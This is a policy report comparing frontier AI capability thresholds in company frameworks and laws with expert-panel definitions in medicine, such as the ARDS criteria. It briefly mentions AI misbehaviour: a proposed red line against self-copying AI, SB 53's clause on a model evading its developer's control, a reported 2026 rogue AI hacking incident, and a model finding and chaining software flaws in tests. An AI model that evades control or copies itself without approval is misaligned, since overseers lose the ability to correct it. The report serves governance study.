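# Defining dangerous AI capability thresholds by expert consensus: lessons from medical definitions

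## Capability thresholds and medical consensus definitions

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers a safety obligation when a model reaches it. The developer may then have to add safeguards, report to a regulator or stop work on the model. AI companies publish their thresholds and the attached obligations in frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" models are the most capable of their time). In most cases, a company writes the thresholds that bind it. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a given model has crossed a threshold.

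Medicine has worked on a similar problem for decades. Doctors treat some serious conditions that no single test can confirm. Committees of specialists define these conditions. Researchers then check whether doctors using a definition agree with one another and whether it predicts deaths, and later committees revise it.

The simplest capability threshold is an if-then rule. For example, a framework might include the rule that if a model can guide a person with basic biology training through making a known pathogen, the company must block such requests and protect the model's files against theft before release. The company can prepare those safeguards early, and it can release weaker models without them. For the rule to work, someone has to decide what "basic training" means, how much help counts as guiding, and which test result would show that a model can give that much help.

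### Four kinds of threshold

Developers and regulators set several kinds of thresholds, and people often confuse them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts rated 98 statements about such thresholds in autumn 2024, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

A training-compute threshold is a set amount of computation, such as the 10^25 operations specified in the EU's AI Act. It attracts lawmakers because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins and an outsider can check it. However, computation is a crude measure of ability, because better methods produce more capable models with the same amount. The experts agreed that computation alone should never determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk (a mean of 1.20). They gave more support to using it to select models for closer testing (0.68),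 although private-sector respondents leaned against even that.

A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, combining how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of cyberattack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. With invented numbers, 1,000 attempts at a 2% success rate and $1 million per success give $20 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the figure becomes $60 million, so the model adds $40 million. It would cross a risk threshold of $30 million in added harm.

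Anterola and colleagues also multiply AI-enabled harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public online service, lower for vetted customers and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download. The same model can therefore fall below a risk threshold under one release plan and above it under another, while its position against a pure capability threshold stays the same. That makes risk the more meaningful quantity, but it is also much harder to estimate. Anterola and colleagues call their cyber inputs illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to support a number. Schuett and colleagues' respondents were neutral (0.00) on making risk thresholds a strict rule for release, mainly because risk estimates are so unreliable. Evaluators can test capability today, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial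 Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an imperfect proxy for risk.

A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold may continue once adequate safeguards are in place. A red line marks something unacceptable whatever the safeguards, so a developer whose model crosses one has to stop. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

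The term "capability threshold" has no settled meaning. Schuett and colleagues included safeguards in their definition, but noted that others use the term for the ability alone and treat safeguards as the response. The narrower definition has a practical advantage because it separates whether a model has a dangerous ability from whether the company has done enough about it.

### Construct, criteria and cut-off

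An operational definition lets different people apply an idea that nobody can observe directly. It has three parts. The construct is what the definition is meant to capture. The criteria are the observable items that stand in for the construct, together with a rule for combining them. The cut-off is the value at which the definition counts as met.

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a useful medical example. In ARDS, inflammation makes the lungs leaky, fluid fills the air sacs and the blood cannot take up enough oxygen. Current definitions derive from the Berlin Definition, which an expert panel produced in 2012. The table compares the Berlin Definition with the "High" threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, whose wording Anterola and colleagues reproduce.

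| Layer | ARDS (Berlin Definition, 2012) | OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Inflammatory injury that floods the lungs | A model that removes the bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks |
| Criteria | Onset within a week of a known trigger; shadows in both lungs on a chest image; fluid that heart failure or fluid overload does not fully explain; poor oxygenation | Automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets; automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities |
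| Combining rule | All four | Either one |
| Cut-off | Oxygen ratio of 300 or less, at a ventilator pressure of at least 5 cmH2O | No number |

The oxygen ratio is the pressure of oxygen in the patient's arterial blood, in millimetres of mercury, divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A patient with a blood oxygen pressure of 70 who is breathing 50% oxygen has a ratio of 140. The definition grades this as moderate, since mild runs from 300 down to 200, moderate from 200 down to 100, and severe below 100.

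The Berlin definition of acute respiratory distress syndrome sets a minimum for the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. The panel added it to fix a problem with the earlier American-European definition, which had no such minimum. The oxygen ratio shifts with this pressure, so a patient could meet the criterion or miss it depending on how the ventilator was set. Balzer, Menk and colleagues (2016), in *Predictors of survival in critically ill patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome*, list this among the earlier definition's faults, along with poor agreement between doctors reading chest X-rays.

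Like the ventilator setting, an AI test harness affects the result. The harness is the software, tools and computing budget a model runs with, and a model with more time and better tools will usually score higher. OpenAI's sentence specifies neither a harness nor a pass mark. The company decides both in its own testing, and Anterola and colleagues point out that reliance on internal, proprietary tests makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

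Medicine had to write definitions of this kind because some conditions are syndromes, clusters of findings that occur together and can have many causes. Among the 442 ARDS patients whom Balzer and colleagues studied, the cause was pneumonia in 242, severe injury in 29 and sepsis that began outside the lungs in 27. No blood test is positive in all such patients and negative in everyone else. Doctors still had to decide whom to treat, and researchers needed to know that trials in different hospitals had enrolled the same sort of patient. Serious help with a weapon is similar. A model might supply missing knowledge, fix a failed experiment or automate a whole task. Evaluators see only indirect signs of this, such as exam-style scores, testers' attempts to draw out harmful behaviour, and trials that compare people working with and without the model. None of these is decisive, but a company still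 has to decide whether to release the model.

### Judging a definition

Ten invented patients illustrate four properties that describe how well a definition performs. The second column gives the reference standard, the best independent evidence of whether the patient has the condition. Two doctors, A and B, apply the same definition without conferring.

| Patient | Truly has the condition | Doctor A | Doctor B | Outcome |
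|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Met | Met | Died |
| 2 | Yes | Met | Met | Died |
| 3 | Yes | Met | Met | Died |
| 4 | Yes | Met | Not met | Survived |
| 5 | Yes | Not met | Not met | Died |
| 6 | No | Met | Met | Survived |
| 7 | No | Met | Not met | Survived |
| 8 | No | Not met | Not met | Survived |
| 9 | No | Not met | Not met | Survived |
| 10 | No | Not met | Not met | Survived |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that an assessor catches. Doctor A catches four of five, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the assessor correctly leaves out. Doctor A leaves out three of five, or 60%. Doctor B reads the criteria more strictly and has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. A stricter cut-off likewise usually produces fewer false alarms and more misses. For AI, a false alarm leads to costly safeguards on a harmless model, and a miss leads to the release of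 a dangerous model without them.

Reliability is how often assessors reach the same verdict on the same case. In an example with ten patients, assessors A and B agree on eight. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, and a statistic called kappa corrects for this. Predictive validity is how well the verdict predicts the outcome that makes the condition matter. In the same example, three of the six patients A judged to meet the definition died (50%), compared with one of the four A judged not to meet it (25%).

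If the rows were AI models, assessors could readily fill in the two middle columns. The other two would stay largely blank because AI panels, unlike medical ones, mostly cannot count deaths.

A definition can separate patients poorly even when there are deaths to check it against. Of the 442 patients studied by Balzer and colleagues, 202 died in hospital. When the Berlin Definition was applied on the first day, 39% of the mild cases died, 44% of the moderate and 53% of the severe. Mortality rose with severity, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. By the third day, the oxygenation index, which also takes account of ventilator pressure, separated patients better: 61% of those at 15 or above died, against 29% of those below. The researchers chose 15 because it gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. They chose and tested it on the same patients in one specialised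 unit, which tends to make a cut-off look better than it is, so it might separate patients less well at another hospital. Their method also relied on a record of deaths, and a panel deciding at what test score a model becomes dangerous has no such record.

### Where thresholds carry legal or public weight

The first broad public commitment came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies could express these thresholds as capabilities, as estimates of risk or in other terms, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them. Raman and colleagues recount that 27 nations and the EU also announced at the summit that they intended to define such thresholds. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still described the companies' thresholds as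 ad hoc and fragmented, with no common minimum.

The EU now has an agency to enforce its thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which gives its provider extra duties. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The European Commission says that the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers with the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters assumed that this meant five to fifteen providers, and warned in a statement in *AI Act Documents* that the compute threshold might soon stop matching that group.

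The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a provider to compare its risk estimates with tiers it set in advance. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, but the provider chooses how much risk is acceptable. Setting the tiers early at least keeps a company from relaxing its standard just before a release. The Code acknowledges that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge".

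The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

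California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, combines several kinds of threshold. Its text, which the archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The act defines that term as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

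- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Information already available elsewhere in substantially similar form does not count. The legislature set numerical thresholds for the severity of harm and the amount of computation, but not for the probability of harm or the model's ability. Developers have to set those thresholds themselves. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this design as a response to fast-moving technology: companies hold most of the expertise, so the state has them disclose their practices and evidence, then checks their claims.

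Statutory wording can also leave out events that most people would expect it to cover. For example, SB 53 lists loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the act did not apply to a 2026 AI hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that state senator Scott Wiener considered this a mistake.

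New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same kind of framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration for large developers has opened, and on 17 November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

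California may go further. On 18 November 2026 it released recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards, which companies now set themselves, and that models be independently tested throughout development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law. The day before their release, Moses (2026) observed in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that current state law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and that any binding requirement would probably meet federal opposition.

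## How AI companies word their thresholds

California and New York leave developers to define their own capability thresholds, so a company's wording determines when its safety obligations begin. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Of the three, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyberattacks.

The companies revise these documents often. This section compares wording from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework, but its *Safety overview* (2026) shows that it was still applying the existing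 thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

The table paraphrases each threshold. "Uplift" is the increase in what a person can accomplish with an AI model compared with doing without it.

| Company and level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | None |
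| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | None |
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
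| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm | None |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Gives the same actors enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Google DeepMind's weapons levels also cover radiological and nuclear threats.

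The obligations also differ. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development for models at the Critical level. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before external release. Anthropic commits to keeping at least its "ASL-3" protections, which include stronger security and automated filters against dangerous requests. It recommends further measures for the whole industry but does not promise to take them alone. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that some of these recommendations were firm commitments in the earlier policy.

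### What each wording measures

OpenAI's cyber levels describe what a model can do. An assessor must check whether the model can break into well-defended systems, but doesn't have to estimate how many criminals would use it or how much damage they would cause, so the levels are comparatively easy to test. However, a model could have the ability and add little danger, for instance if defenders used it to repair flaws before attackers could exploit them.

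OpenAI's High level for biology measures uplift as well as ability, because it depends on how much more a model helps a novice than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would.

Google DeepMind defines its critical levels by added expected harm, relative to a world without generative AI. Like any risk threshold, these levels are harder to assess than ability alone, and the company accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also sets "alert thresholds", which draw on test results and expert opinion, to flag a model before it reaches a critical level.

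Anthropic defines its novel-weapons threshold by the human expertise a model can replace. The policy's footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design, test and spread a new agent capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses the threshold if its help lets the team do this without the specialist. An assessor can break the specialist's job into tasks and test the model on each, although success on written tasks might not carry over to work that depends on laboratory skill.

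The choice of baseline matters too. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task without AI, and three successive models raise the figure to 14%, 18% and 22%. Each model adds four percentage points over the previous one, but the third is twelve points above the original baseline. A fixed baseline shows this total increase, but it becomes harder to reproduce over time because search engines and laboratory software now have AI built in. Anthropic's non-novel threshold does not state a baseline.

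### One model, different verdicts

The same capability can trigger safeguards under one company's policy but not another's, as happened with two models released in April 2026. In tests reported by Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models with confidence, but no earlier model in the comparison had completed the attack. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it did not require the company to restrict the model, though Anthropic was free to do so.

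A model could also cross OpenAI's High cyber line without crossing Google DeepMind's, if its abilities added little expected harm. A model that excelled at mass fraud but couldn't break into a well-defended network might do the reverse, if an assessor counted many small frauds as "high impact cyber attacks". Those frauds could do great damage in total. In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative calculation, about 73% of the added cyber harm came from phishing, email fraud and common malware.

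All three companies set roughly the same lower threshold for biology, but they handle doubt differently. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as over its threshold, as a precaution. Later that year, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High while stating that it had no definitive evidence. In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its critical level. From these decisions alone, an outsider cannot tell whether Gemini 3 Pro was less helpful to an attacker or whether Google DeepMind wanted stronger evidence. Similarly, two doctors who share a definition of sepsis can treat different patients if one treats whenever sepsis is possible and the other waits for confirmation.

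In August 2026, OpenAI again acted under uncertainty. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it had paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

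These results are strong, but OpenAI's definition refers to flaws of all severity levels in "many" hardened critical systems. The announcement describes expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had to treat these two successes, together with its benchmark results, as good evidence about many other systems. That inference is reasonable, but another assessor could have required attacks on five or ten systems.

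### One threshold, phrase by phrase

Anthropic's non-novel threshold, a single sentence, covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives undergraduate degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of a basic background. Assessors have to settle what each phrase means before they can use evidence to judge whether a system meets the threshold.

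| Phrase | What the assessor must decide | Evidence that would then settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "significantly help" | What to compare the model with, and how large a difference counts | A trial in which similar people attempt the same tasks with and without the model |
| "individuals or groups" | How many people, with how much time and money | Trials with teams of that size, budget and deadline |
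| "basic technical backgrounds" | Whether any science degree counts, or only one with laboratory training | Trial results broken down by degree and laboratory experience |
| "create/obtain and deploy" | Whether the model must help with every step or only the hardest | Results for each step, and specialists' views on which steps defeat most attempts |
| "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | How many casualties count as catastrophic, and how likely they must be | Casualty estimates for the weapons such a group could produce |

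The phrase "significantly help" does not specify how much help is significant. If 2 of 100 participants complete a task without the model and 6 of 100 complete it with the model, one assessor could call the help significant because the success rate tripled, while another could disagree because 94 people still failed. A larger trial would measure the difference more precisely, but someone would still have to choose the cut-off.

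The range of possible backgrounds is just as wide. A mathematics graduate and a microbiology graduate both have undergraduate science degrees, but only the microbiologist is likely to have grown bacteria in a laboratory. A model might help the microbiologist much more than the mathematician, who cannot carry out its instructions. The same model could therefore fall below the threshold in a trial that recruited mostly mathematicians and above it in one that recruited mostly microbiologists.

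The companies also mean different things by extreme harm. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and says it does not follow any statutory definition. An attack that killed 500 people would far exceed the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's SB 53 but fall short of OpenAI's, and it is unclear whether it would meet Anthropic's definition.

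Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the non-novel threshold. The sentence was unchanged in July. Anthropic also wrote that many existing models already passed its novel-weapons threshold if the wording was read literally, and in May it replaced that wording with the more detailed version described above.

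### What outside comparisons found

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared twelve companies' published policies. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Nine stated how often the company would test its models, and all twelve had some mechanism for accountability. These counts show that the policies have a similar structure, but not that two companies would reach the same verdict on a model, since a vague threshold is counted the same as a precise one.

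In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18% and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

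Thresholds fall mainly under risk analysis and evaluation, where even this combination of best practices would have scored only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers found that thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, and that companies qualified major decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

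The overall scores are less informative than these specific findings. Stelling and colleagues deliberately marked down discretionary language, so a company that preferred flexibility was bound to lose points. They scored whether a commitment appeared in the document, not whether it was a good one or whether the company kept it. The reviewers discussed their scores until little disagreement remained, so the results do not show how closely independent scorers would have agreed. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since rewritten.

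### Fixed tests and flexible wording

The companies' main argument for flexible wording is that tests go out of date. Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

Anthropic's first policy named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Its evaluators later switched to tasks they considered better. Because the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first, Anthropic had to report a possible breach. The company concluded that it needed more flexibility.

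In a more recent example, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that test material had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. If OpenAI had used an ExploitBench score as its threshold in 2025, it could not have known whether Astra's result reflected skill or memory.

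A fixed test can also miss a dangerous model. In the simulated network attack, performance rose by up to 59% when testers increased the computing budget tenfold, with no sign of levelling off. A model could therefore fail the test at the budget a framework specifies but succeed for an attacker who used more computing power.

Flexible wording also has a drawback, because the company interprets it when finding that a model crosses the threshold would delay its product. Stelling and colleagues describe a case at xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final framework, released in August, no longer contained them. This does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but outsiders could see the change because the thresholds were specific. They could not have noticed a similar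 shift in how a company interpreted the word "significantly".

Vague wording also weakens the law. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own framework, so a regulator must first establish what the developer promised. Anthropic recognises that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should ultimately judge whether a developer's safety case is adequate.

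The argument that tests become outdated justifies leaving named benchmarks and pass marks out of a framework, but not leaving the other terms undefined. Although a benchmark can stop being useful within months, "a biology graduate with no laboratory experience" will mean the same thing in five years. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold already states the team's resources, the baseline year and the approximate number of specialists without naming a test, and its non-novel threshold could do the same. The Berlin Definition of ARDS likewise combines fixed numbers with criteria that doctors have to judge.

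A company can still choose its tests before it sees the results. Anterola and colleagues credit OpenAI with doing so for GPT-5.5, whose published safety report gave results against criteria set in advance. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's 2025 version, objected that it contains almost nothing about the tests, so readers have to look for them in the report on each model.

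## Who convenes the panel and who sits on it

A company that interprets its own threshold has a stake in whether a model crosses it. In medicine, a group of experts called a definition panel instead writes one definition for everyone to use. But the experts may have interests of their own, and someone has to choose them.

Membership matters because evidence alone rarely determines a cut-off. The risk of stroke rises gradually with blood pressure, and no point on the curve separates the sick from the healthy, so a panel has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each case it catches. A stroke specialist sees what happens when patients are treated too late, while a family doctor sees more people who feel well but take pills for decades because of a borderline reading. Both can read the same trials in good faith and prefer different cut-offs. Voting can combine the members' preferences,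 but it cannot add a view that none of them holds.

### Industry ties on medical panels

Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, examined who sat on American panels that had changed the definition of a common disease. They listed conditions based on the costliest diseases and best-selling drugs in the United States, then looked for the most recent panel publication on each since 2000, which yielded 16 publications on 14 conditions.

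Ten of the 16 panels widened the definition, so that more people would count as ill. One narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. Some panels created a category of "pre-disease", as the 2003 hypertension panel did with "pre-hypertension". Others lowered a threshold or adopted tests that detect a disease earlier. None rigorously assessed the harm that a wider definition might do.

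Fourteen panels published a disclosure section. On average, 75% of their members had financial ties to drug, device or similar companies, and members with ties typically had them to seven companies each. People with ties led 12 of the panels. Most of the companies with the widest connections sold or were developing treatments for the disease in question. GSK, which makes asthma drugs, had paid 20 of the 24 members of a 2009 asthma panel as consultants, advisers or speakers.

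Moynihan and colleagues acknowledge that these figures do not show that the ties caused the widening. Nearly every panel had members with ties, so there was no comparison group of experts without ties judging the same evidence. New tests and new findings about risk also lead panels towards earlier diagnosis, whether or not their members have ties. A wider definition is not necessarily worse, either. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* points out that diagnosing high blood pressure early can lead people to change their habits or take medicines that help them.

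The study's data show no simple link between the share of members with ties and the direction of the change. Moynihan and colleagues give that share for 12 panels, and the table lists the five with the highest shares and the three with the lowest.

| Panel | Members with industry ties | Effect on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 2011 | 12 of 12 | Unclear |
| Asthma, 2009 | 23 of 24 | Unclear |
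| Multiple sclerosis, 2010 | 17 of 18 | Widened |
| Asthma, 2007 | 16 of 18 | Unclear |
| Anaemia in chronic kidney disease, 2012 | 15 of 17 | Narrowed |
| Alzheimer's disease, 2011 | 26 of 46 | Widened |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, 2012 | 5 of 9 | Widened |
| Rheumatoid arthritis, 2010 | 17 of 35 | Widened |

Only one of the five panels with the highest shares of members with industry ties clearly widened its definition, while all three with the lowest shares did. The anaemia panel narrowed its definition even though 13 of its 17 members had ties to Amgen, which sells an anaemia drug. Eight panels are far too few to conclude that ties discourage widening, but they suggest that the number of ties poorly predicts what a panel will decide.

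The study could also have missed some influence. It counted only the ties that members disclosed, and it examined what panels decided but not how their topics were chosen or which experts declined to join. A stronger test would give the same evidence to two panels of similar specialists, one with industry ties and one without.

### Two remedies and their record

From 1977 to 2013 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, held consensus conferences on disputed medical questions. It chose panellists who had no financial stake in the question and had not publicly taken a side. Researchers who did have a stake presented their evidence in open session, and the panel then wrote its statement without them. Moynihan and colleagues cite the programme as a model for panels free of conflicts of interest.

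Independence did not guarantee that others would accept a panel's conclusions. In January 1997 an NIH panel decided that the evidence did not justify recommending mammograms to every woman in her forties. The US Senate responded by voting 98–0 for a non-binding resolution in favour of screening. In March the National Cancer Institute, itself part of the NIH, recommended a mammogram every one to two years for women in this age group. Deciding whom to screen, like defining a disease, means choosing a cut-off that trades missed cases against false alarms. The NIH closed the programme in 2013, by which time many other organisations were reviewing medical evidence.

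The other remedy was to set rules about conflicts of interest. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended that panels writing clinical guidelines generally exclude people with conflicts. In 2011 it added that if a panel could not avoid including some conflicted members, they should be a minority and the chair should have no conflict. Moynihan and colleagues compared panels that published before 2012 with panels that published in 2012. The average share of members with ties to companies was 74% in the first group and 76% in the second, though the typical number of companies per tied member fell from seven to four. This was an early test, since some of the 2012 panels had probably chosen their members before the recommendations appeared.

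Disclosure had become routine by then, but it does not remove a conflict. Recusal, in which members sit out decisions that affect a company they have ties to, works only when few members have such ties. AstraZeneca, Boehringer Ingelheim and GSK each had ties to 11 of the 12 members of the 2011 panel on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, so recusing everyone with a tie to any of them would have left at most one member.

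The main argument for keeping insiders is that they know the most. People who have run trials know which measurements are unreliable and which promising results later failed. Moynihan and colleagues accept that senior specialists without industry ties may be harder to find. A panel of outsiders also depends on its witnesses and may not notice what they leave out. The NIH format partly solved this problem, because rival researchers could correct one another in public and much of their evidence was already in print.

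### Why AI panels are harder to fill

That safeguard is weaker for AI, because the companies hold most of the evidence. They test models months before anyone outside can use them, and they know things about the results that outsiders can't learn from the scores. OpenAI, for example, suspected that ExploitBench material had leaked into Astra's training data. A panel modelled on the NIH conferences could question company staff and then decide without them, but it would also need the power to see results that the companies had not chosen to present.

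Governments don't necessarily have the legal power to access AI models. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of such a power among the gaps in British law, along with the lack of a definition of harms and acceptable risks.

Secrecy restricts membership further. Some knowledge about weapons is classified, including knowledge that would help a panel judge where most attempts to build a weapon fail. Only people with security clearance can discuss it, and many of them work for defence agencies or government laboratories. A cleared subgroup could write the criteria for weapons and publish them without the reasoning, because the reasoning might help an attacker. Outside experts could then apply the criteria but couldn't check whether they were sensible.

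Drug companies usually gain from wider disease definitions because more patients need treatment, but AI developers usually gain from narrower definitions of dangerous capability because fewer of their models trigger safety obligations. Some politicians also prefer narrower definitions. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that preventing excessive rules was one aim of the US administration's new AI task force.

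Some people may also benefit from over-warning. A low threshold brings work to firms that sell audits and safety tests, and attention to researchers and campaigners who have warned about the danger. A large developer might welcome obligations that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Panelists may have non-financial interests as well. For example, a researcher who built a well-known benchmark may want it among the criteria. The Institute of Medicine's reports likewise treated academic advancement as a possible conflict of interest.

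A convener can exclude people with a stake in the outcome or balance them against one another. Excluding them could leave too few members who have worked on the most capable models. Balancing them keeps that knowledge on the panel, but opposing members may agree only on words such as "significant" or "serious", which each side can interpret in its own way, and the definition would then still be vague.

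*Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a 14-member steering committee that shows what a balanced group can look like. Most members were academics. The others included an official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. No member was listed as an employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and none tested those companies' models for a living.

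### What 166 experts preferred

Schuett and colleagues asked in a survey who should set AI thresholds. They invited 379 people in September and October 2024: 268 from a network of policy experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of the 379, 166 took part (43.8%) and 116 finished the survey. Academia, government, business and civil society each made up between a fifth and roughly a quarter of respondents, and almost a third of respondents lived in the United States.

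The scores below are averages on the survey's scale from −2 to 2.

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

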